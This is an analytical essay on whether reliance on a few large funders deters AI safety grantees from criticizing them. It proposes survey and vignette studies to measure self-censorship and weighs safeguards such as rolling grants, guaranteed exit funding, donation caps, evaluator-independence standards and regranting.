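Researchers can use a vignette experiment to ask grantees to predict what somebody else would do, rather than asking about themselves. Everyone reads a short story in which one or two details are randomly varied. The story might be about the director of a small AI safety group who has drafted a well-argued post saying that a large foundation's strategy is mistaken. In half the copies the foundation supplies 70% of her budget, and in the other half it supplies none. Respondents estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that she publishes the post.

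Her argument is the same in every copy, so its quality can't explain a difference in readers' answers. The method also doesn't require anyone to admit to self-censorship. If 200 people read each version and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about ±6 points.

Varying when the director's grant ends would also help separate fear of funders from fear of colleagues. In some copies her renewal is due in two months, and in others she has just signed a three-year grant. If respondents think she is much more likely to publish with the three-year grant, they believe funding holds people like her back. If they think she would hesitate equally in every version, they may believe she is worried about her colleagues.

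The endorsement experiment was the closest method to this one in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test. In it, the researcher attaches a sensitive position to an otherwise innocent question and checks whether the answers change. Its estimate was off by 2.8 points. Rosenfeld and colleagues could compare that estimate with real votes, but answers about the director in the story can't be checked against real behavior because the director doesn't exist. Respondents who have heard rumors about a vindictive funder will predict silence even if they and everyone they know speak freely. A vignette therefore measures what people in the field believe about dependence, not how much criticism has gone unpublished.

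### Signed and anonymous opinions

A more direct test is to compare the opinions people express anonymously with those they express under their names. A researcher could ask 400 grantees whether they agree that their main funder trusts AI companies too much. A random half would answer anonymously, and the other half would be told that their names will appear with their answers. If 50% agreed anonymously and 30% agreed under their names, about 20% of the group would share the criticism but be unwilling to put their names to it. The margin of error on that 20% would be about ±10 points.

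Part of that gap would come from shyness, fear of colleagues or dislike of publicity. The researcher could isolate the funder's effect by showing some people's answers only to their funder and others' only to their colleagues. But few ethics boards would like this design, because it exposes grantees to the punishment being studied. Participants would have to be free to skip any question, and the researcher would count skipped questions as part of the result.

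Employees of AI companies have already provided a rough version of this comparison. Their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Organizers let people sign anonymously, and on the day of publication 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) had done so.

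Nearly a quarter of these supporters hid their names, although senior executives at several of the companies had signed openly. Some may have feared their managers anyway, while others may have wanted to avoid journalists, strangers online or trouble with a future employer. The count also leaves out anyone who agreed but wouldn't sign even anonymously. If a similar share of AI safety grantees hid their names, it would therefore be weak evidence about funders unless a smaller share of independent researchers did the same.

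### Public criticism before and after June 2024

Researchers could also use evidence that already exists. If the 2024 exits frightened the grantees who kept their funding, those grantees should have published less criticism of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy afterwards than one would otherwise expect. Organizations that didn't depend on the money can show what to expect. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

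effect = (dependent after − dependent before) − (independent after − independent before)

Here is how it might look with 60 organizations of each kind:

| Organizations | Critical posts, June 2023 to June 2024 | Critical posts, June 2024 to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on Good Ventures | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Independent of it | 18 | 27 | +9 |

The effect is −4 − 9 = −13, so about 13 critical posts would be missing from the dependent organizations in the second year. A simple before-and-after count would have shown only four missing, because it would not have accounted for the new reasons to criticize that the exits gave everyone.

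The comparison is valid only if, without the exits, criticism would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers could check whether it changed similarly in earlier years, but not whether it would have continued to. The independent organizations might have been angrier about the exits, or closer to the people who lost money.

The researcher would also have to classify organizations by their budgets before June 2024. A group that lost its grant in the exits belongs in neither row, because it was no longer dependent and had a new grievance. People who don't know who wrote each post should decide whether it counts as criticism. The second period should end before October 2025, when Good Ventures partly reopened some areas.

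Even if all this went well, there would probably be too few critical posts to draw a conclusion. If critical posts appear at random, the margin of error on the −13 is about ±17, so the true effect could easily be zero. One prolific critic, such as Habryka, could account for the whole increase among independent organizations. Counting the organizations that published any criticism, instead of the posts, would prevent that but make the numbers even smaller.

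The method would also miss self-censorship that began before the exits. If dependent grantees were already too afraid to speak in 2023, their count would be low in both years, and the comparison would show no effect.

### Testing Hendrycks's explanation

The MisAnthropic Statement offers a better opportunity, because everyone had the same text to accept or reject. Hendrycks said that some groups agreed with it in private but feared for their relationships or funding. The list of names can't confirm this, because the form on the statement's website requires a full name and doesn't allow anonymous signatures. Supporters who were afraid to sign are therefore missing from the list, just as opponents are.

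A university team could confidentially ask staff at AI safety organizations whether they agreed with each of the statement's three sentences. It would then ask whether they had signed the statement, whether they had known about it before it appeared, and whether they depended on Coefficient or had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic or its staff.

Only people who agreed with all three sentences could have censored themselves by not signing. In a hypothetical sample of 100 such people, 50 depend on Coefficient and 50 have none of these ties. If 5 of the dependent people (10%) and 15 of the others (30%) signed, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±15. That would support Hendrycks. Equal signing rates would count against the theory that grants kept people from signing. If few of the people who didn't sign had agreed with the text, the groups that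 told CAIS they were afraid may have said so only to be polite.

Some people dislike signing anything, and they may be more common among grantees. The team could check whether the same people had signed CAIS's earlier statement on extinction risk, which didn't attack a company. If dependent people signed that statement as readily as everyone else, a general dislike of petitions wouldn't explain why they avoided this one.

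Memory is a bigger difficulty. Moskovitz criticized Anthropic the day after the statement appeared, and some people may now remember agreeing with the statement more than they did, while others may have persuaded themselves that they never agreed. The study would therefore need to start within weeks. Hendrycks was also talking about organizations, so the team would have to ask directors separately whether their group had a policy on signing. An employee who would have signed may have stayed off the list because their director was afraid.

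### A small field

All these designs may need more people than AI safety can supply. But a survey can reach much of a small field, which reduces random error. If 600 people work at grant-funded organizations and 300 answer a direct question, the random error is about ±4 points, compared with nearly ±6 for 300 answers from a huge population.

The 300 who don't answer are a bigger problem. If 30% of the respondents have held back, the share among all 600 could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. Getting another hundred people to reply would help more than any change in how the question is asked.

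People at the same organization also share a funder, a grant renewal date and often a director who has told them what not to say. Ten replies from one group therefore provide less information about dependence on funders than one reply from each of ten groups. If five people reply per organization and their answers are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2), 400 replies provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

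Keeping respondents anonymous is also hard in such a small field. For example, there may be only one Washington policy group that has fewer than ten staff and gets most of its money from Coefficient, so those details would identify whoever runs it. The survey should ask about budgets in broad bands, never ask for the organization's name, and publish no result for a group of fewer than ten respondents. It should let respondents choose from broad categories of criticism, such as the funder's strategy, its conduct or its ties to a company, because a detailed complaint can reveal who made it. Without those details, the survey can't assess whether the withheld criticism was sound.

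Both frightened grantees and skeptical funders have to trust whoever runs the study. Coefficient has the best list of grantees, but those who are afraid of it are unlikely to say so in a survey it sends them. Lightcone and CAIS have publicly taken sides. A university survey group with no AI safety grants would be a better choice, especially if it worked with one prominent believer in the chilling effect and one prominent skeptic. The two would agree on the questions and the analysis before anyone saw the responses.

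A government research council or a foundation that gives nothing to AI safety could fund the study. If neither was interested, several AI safety funders could pay the university in full at the start, under a contract that gave them no access to the answers and no power to stop publication. Some grantees would still distrust a study that Coefficient helped fund, so Coefficient probably shouldn't contribute.

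### The study most worth doing

The best single design would compare what each person believes in private with what the same person is willing to sign. This needs fewer people than a list experiment and records a real decision, unlike a vignette. It would work as follows:

1. The university team invites staff who depend heavily on Coefficient, and people in similar jobs who get no money from it and don't expect to apply.
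2. Everyone privately rates twelve critical statements, ranging from mild to severe. Six criticize Coefficient or Good Ventures. The other six criticize something with no power over anyone's grant, such as a recent AI law.
3. The team then asks each person which of the criticisms they agreed with it may publish under their name. Participants know from the start that this optional step is coming.
4. For each person, the team calculates the share of those criticisms that they declined to sign, separately for the funder and for the law.

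The criticisms of the law show how reluctant people are to sign things in general. The independent participants show how reluctant people are to criticize a powerful funder even when they don't depend on it, for instance because they have friends who work there. Any reluctance left after accounting for both is the extra amount that goes with dependence.

| Participants | Funder criticisms they wouldn't sign | Criticisms of the law they wouldn't sign | Difference |
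|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Independent | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

In this invented example, dependence accounts for 30 − 5 = 25 points. With 200 people in each group who agree with at least one criticism of each kind, a standard deviation of 40 points and the clustering described above, the margin of error would be about ±11 points. With 100 people in each group, it would be ±15 points, still small enough to detect a 25-point effect.

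The team should repeat the study a year later, because some participants will have had their grants renewed by then. If someone refuses to sign a criticism two months before a renewal but signs it just after receiving three years of funding, that is much better evidence of self-censorship than a difference between two people with different grants. Participants who change their private opinion between the two rounds would need separate analysis.

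Believers and skeptics should agree beforehand on what results would change their minds. They might decide that an effect under 10 points is too small to matter. An effect of 25 points, with a margin of ±11, would then be clear evidence of a chilling effect, particularly if people signed more after their renewals. An effect of zero with the same margin would be evidence against a large chilling effect, though it couldn't quite rule out one of 10 points.

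Other results would point to different causes. If dependent participants privately agreed with few criticisms of the funder but readily signed those they did agree with, selection or sincere agreement with the funder would explain their silence better than fear. If both groups signed criticisms of the law but not of the funder, they would be more worried about colleagues' reactions, or the funder's influence over the field, than about their own grants. If most of the dependent grantees refused to take part, the study would have failed, though each side would probably claim the refusals as evidence.

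## Safeguards for grantee independence

Funders and grantees can make criticism safer without waiting for such a study. In the earlier model, a grantee speaks if the benefit to her exceeds p × L + s, so a safeguard can lower the chance she thinks she has of losing money (p), the amount she would lose (L) or the disapproval she expects from colleagues (s). Most proposals concern the amount, probably because it is the easiest of the three to put in a contract.

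### Longer grants and guaranteed exits

AI safety groups have already had some long, unrestricted grants. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records a general support grant of $1.25 million over two years, awarded in November 2022. General support lets the grantee decide how to spend the money, so a funder that dislikes one project can't easily stop it.

But a long grant mostly postpones the danger. If the group that gets $1.4 million a year signs a three-year grant, its director has little to fear at first but three times as much to lose at the next renewal. She is better off only if the added risk falls from 5% to below about 1.7% by then, perhaps because the funder has forgotten the criticism or the offended program officer has left.

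A rolling grant would better protect a grantee's independence. Each year the funder would decide only whether to add another year to the end of a three-year grant. If it refused, the grantee would still have two years of income while it looked for another donor.

The security of a multi-year grant costs the funder money when a grantee does poor work. Suppose a funder promises ten groups $1.4 million a year each for three years, $42 million in all, and one group collapses after the first year. With yearly renewals, the funder could have kept the remaining $2.8 million, about 7% of the total.

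Funders can also soften a refusal by paying for an orderly exit. *Leaving with Care* (2026), by Eszter Filippinyi and Cheri-Leigh Erasmus and published by the donor collaborative TAI, describes groups that lose staff, close programs or shut down when a funder leaves, and argues that an exit needn't become a crisis. Wild Animal Initiative had two more years of funding after Good Ventures announced its exits. That helped the group, but it can't have encouraged anyone to speak up in 2023, because nobody knew then that Good Ventures would provide it.

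An exit grant can affect candor only if the funder guarantees it in advance. Suppose the funder promises every group another year of funding after a refused renewal, and our group could use that year to replace half of its $1.4 million. L then falls to $700,000, and the expected loss falls from $70,000 to $35,000. If 100 groups with $1 million grants come up for renewal each year and the funder refuses ten, the guarantee costs $10 million a year. The guarantee would have to cover every group, because covering only critics would give a failing group a reason to publish a criticism just before its renewal.

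### Promises, contracts and complaints

Written promises are common in wider philanthropy. Civil Society's *Community funders pledge 'open and trusting' grantmaking* (2026) reports that almost 200 British funders have signed eight commitments, including to accept risk, be open and enable flexibility. None of the eight mentions criticism of the funder. A funder could easily add one that does, but it would lower p only if somebody else could check that the funder kept it. For example, a grant contract could let a grantee who loses a renewal after criticizing the funder ask an outside reviewer to compare the program officer's recommendations from before and after the criticism, though officers might then write less frankly.

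Some grantees limit which agreements they will sign. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rules out funding that would give a funder editorial control or forbid an area of research. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI promises never to enter an agreement that would jeopardize its freedom to comment on publicly available models, although confidentiality agreements often stop it from discussing models before release. These rules keep a funder or client from buying silence outright, but they do little about p, because a donor who dislikes a report can still decline to give again.

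Complaints need a different kind of protection. MATS publishes a whistleblower policy on its *Financial Transparency* page, but such policies usually protect employees who report their own organization. That wouldn't help the head of MATS complain about Coefficient. Several funders could pay an ombudsman some years in advance to handle complaints like that. The ombudsman would hold each complaint until, say, three grantees had made a similar one, and then pass it on without names. This would help grantees who are each waiting for someone else to complain first, but a complaint that only one grantee had might never be passed on.

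If a donor publishes what it won't fund, groups working on excluded subjects also have less reason to think they are being punished for their opinions. Explaining each funding decision would be more precise, but it would take up grantmakers' time.

### Limiting or refusing a funder's money

A group could refuse to let any one funder supply more than half of its budget. This works well only if other donors are available. Our group has a $2 million budget, with $1.4 million from its main funder and $600,000 from others. If it can't find more money elsewhere, it can accept only $600,000 from the main funder, and its budget shrinks to $1.2 million. It would give up $800,000 a year for certain to reduce an expected loss from $70,000 to $30,000.

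METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, once had a cap of this kind for a group of donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has since become stricter and, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. It still uses a lot of free access to the companies' models.

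Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR and ARC, the Alignment Research Center, had also mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to minimize conflicts of interest. For ARC, he pointed to its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, who was at Open Philanthropy.

The records only partly support Habryka. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. The larger one covered two years from November 2022, so it may still have been funding ARC when he wrote. When someone mentioned the earlier funding, he accepted that the conflict could evidently be overcome. ARC may have avoided further grants, but it had no lasting rule against taking Open Philanthropy's money.

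METR names more than a dozen funders, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. The list omits Open Philanthropy and Coefficient, which fits Habryka's account. But it ends with "many others", and METR's published rule against certain donors covers company employees, not Coefficient. Another participant in Habryka's discussion, who had looked through Open Philanthropy's technical grants, thought METR was one of the main recipients.

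Habryka argued that METR and ARC made other groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy by taking a huge fraction of the money that came from elsewhere. Suppose five groups need $4 million each, and the main funder and all the other donors have $10 million each to give. If the money is spread evenly, every group gets half its budget from the main funder. If two groups refuse that funder's money, they need $8 million from the other donors, which leaves only $2 million for the remaining three. Those three then get $10 million of their combined $12 million budget, or 83%, from the main funder.

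The example assumes that the other donors would have given the same amount to AI safety anyway. That may be true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, both of which METR lists, but it is less likely to be true of Pew or Packard. One forum user congratulated Barnes on the Audacious money because it showed that METR could raise funds from outside effective altruism.

Refusing money also slows the work. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that its fundraising somewhat limited its hiring. Personal ties remain after the funding ends. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, the former head of Open Philanthropy was once an unpaid adviser to METR and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Cotra is now on METR's technical staff.

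Transluce has made the opposite choice about company employees. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It publishes these percentages every year, so readers can take them into account when judging its reports on Anthropic, but disclosure doesn't reduce what Transluce could lose. If a harsh report led Anthropic employees to halve their donations, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

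Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends a third approach, paying evaluators fairly for their work, as in more established industries. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was testing, though its funding would still come from the companies being evaluated.

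### A standard for independent evaluators

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like that of its senior staff. The signatories wanted companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent" and have full control over what they publish. At a minimum, they said, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

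They also wanted protection from retaliation by the company, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Such funding would lower both p and L. The letter does not specify who should provide it.

The minimum conditions for independence do not cover charitable donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that these donors tie the forum's members closely to the industry. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a forum member, had worked for OpenAI and the funder Longview, and had co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman asked readers how they would feel about the same arrangement among oil companies.

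He anticipated the objection that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, as Moskovitz and Tuna have. He replied that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust an evaluator. His test, taken from METR's own policy, was whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published every detail of a conflict.

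People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. He read it and was not reassured. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that it is full of loopholes:

- Evaluators must report staff who work for the company at the same time, but not those who recently left it or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
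- The rule on control applies to the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held.
- Donors can have stakes in AI companies that the evaluator does not disclose.

Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic before it went public. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which the checklist didn't require. His example for competitors is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, but he acknowledged that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

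Bak-Coleman documented ties and gaps in the rules but did not identify a report that an evaluator had softened. Closing the gaps would help readers decide which evaluators to trust. It would do less for an evaluator who is afraid of her donors, because disclosing her dependence does not change p, L or s.

### Regranting and the endowment dispute

A large donor can also hand decisions to another grantmaker, a practice called regranting. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy and EA Funds began to separate. One stated aim was to increase people's "willingness to disagree with Open Philanthropy". *EA Funds organisational update* explains that Open Philanthropy had been paying EA Funds' whole operations budget. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund both worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organization.

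Both chairs agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a two-for-one match of up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. The size of its contribution then depended largely on how much other donors chose to give. The match also required the funds to continue operating broadly as before, so a fund that changed course sharply might have lost it.

At first, the Long-Term Future Fund expected independence to leave it short of money. It expected about $120,000 a month from other donors, which the match would raise to $360,000. It wanted to support about $1 million of projects a month, so it expected to turn away about $640,000 worth each month. Donors gave more than expected, and the fund had used its whole match by December. By then, the Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match.

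A regranter with a yearly budget still has to please its donor every year. In a comment on Berger's announcement of the 2024 exits, a forum user proposed that Good Ventures fund endowments instead. It would give a single large sum to a legally independent organization, which could either spend the money quickly and dissolve or pay it out slowly. If the organization funded something strange, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

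Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had politely told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse. People would hold him and Tuna responsible for whatever their money eventually funded, no matter who made the decisions in between. As evidence, he said people in San Francisco had blamed him over Chesa Boudin, the district attorney whom one of his grantees later supported.

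Habryka agreed with Moskovitz about the blame. He also disliked using an endowment to hide a connection, because putting layers between a donor and a project damages trust. But he thought an endowment would make funding more diverse, which Moskovitz had said he wanted. He didn't consider the risk to the couple's reputation a good altruistic reason to refuse, though he added that it was their money.

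Moskovitz said he was sympathetic to the idea of an endowment and might come back to it in some years if real plurality proved impossible. Another participant, who had argued for an endowment many times, thought it was already too late.

The two men mostly agreed that an endowment would protect grantees but not Good Ventures. It would protect grantees because the new organization could support a critic without asking Good Ventures. The San Francisco example is good evidence that Good Ventures would remain exposed, but it doesn't bear on the protection of grantees. How much an endowment would help grantees depends on its size and who ran it. At a payout of 5% a year, giving away $20 million annually would take an endowment of $400 million, as much as Coefficient's listed AI safety grants for all of 2025. If its managers consulted the same advisers as Coefficient, both funders would refuse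 a critic with a bad reputation.

A donor might also give less if giving meant losing control. Moskovitz had already stopped funding the rationality community, partly to avoid being responsible for it. He wrote that he couldn't control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it." Pressing such a donor to endow independent grantmakers could reduce the total funding for grantees, and some would lose more than they had ever risked by speaking out.

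### Cremer's reforms and money for critics

After funders wrote under *Democratising Risk* that they wanted to support criticism, Cremer sent them a list of changes, *EA Structural Reforms*. She divided it into reforms she was pretty sure about, for which she wanted someone hired full-time, and ideas that needed more research. These are the ones that matter most for dependent grantees:

| Proposal | Her confidence | Likely effect on a dependent grantee |
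|---|---|---|
| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | Pretty sure | Lowers both the loss and the social penalty |
| Each institution halves its reliance on effective altruist funders within five years | Pretty sure | Lowers the loss, if outside donors exist |
| Detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking | Pretty sure | May lower the believed risk a little |
| Collective funding decisions within five years | Pretty sure | Makes one donor's anger less dangerous and peers' opinions more important |
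| A yearly forum where members vote on their worries about central organizations | Pretty sure | Lowers the social penalty by showing that others agree |
| A "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy | Less sure | Gives critics another source of income |

She also wanted institutions to list their funders on their websites, and conferences to hold debates instead of friendly interviews with leaders and feature central talks by outside academics who disagree with the movement. Her less certain ideas included giving good journalists full access and no longer letting directors make strategic, funding and hiring decisions alone. Several of these proposals would address the social penalty for dissent, which longer grants and exit guarantees do not.

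Collective funding decisions would be the slowest of her reforms. She proposed starting with small pots of money in a safe cause area, and having randomly chosen members evaluate the decisions of one existing committee. If 20 members each spent two hours on each of the 878 applications that the Long-Term Future Fund received in a year, the work would take about 35,000 hours, a year's work for more than 17 full-time staff. Reviewing a random tenth of the decisions would take about 3,500 hours and might still deter a committee from punishing a critic. Dissenters could still lose funding under a vote, because a majority can dislike a critic as much as a donor can.

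The counter foundation would pay people to criticize. Cremer wanted different, independent people to run it on its own donations, with a minimum budget tied to what other funders in the movement spend. A minimum of 1% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expected to direct to AI in 2026 would be $10 million, enough for 50 critics at $200,000 each. This funding would be a much stronger incentive than a contest prize. A director who feared for her grant could also give a criticism to one of these critics to check and publish without naming her.

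But if Good Ventures supplied the minimum each year, the critics would depend on one of the donors they were meant to investigate, and only an endowment or a long contract would prevent that. Because their jobs would depend on finding fault, they would also have a reason to find it where there was none. The foundation would therefore need a way to dismiss people for bad work but not for unwelcome conclusions, which is the same problem its critics would be investigating at other funders.
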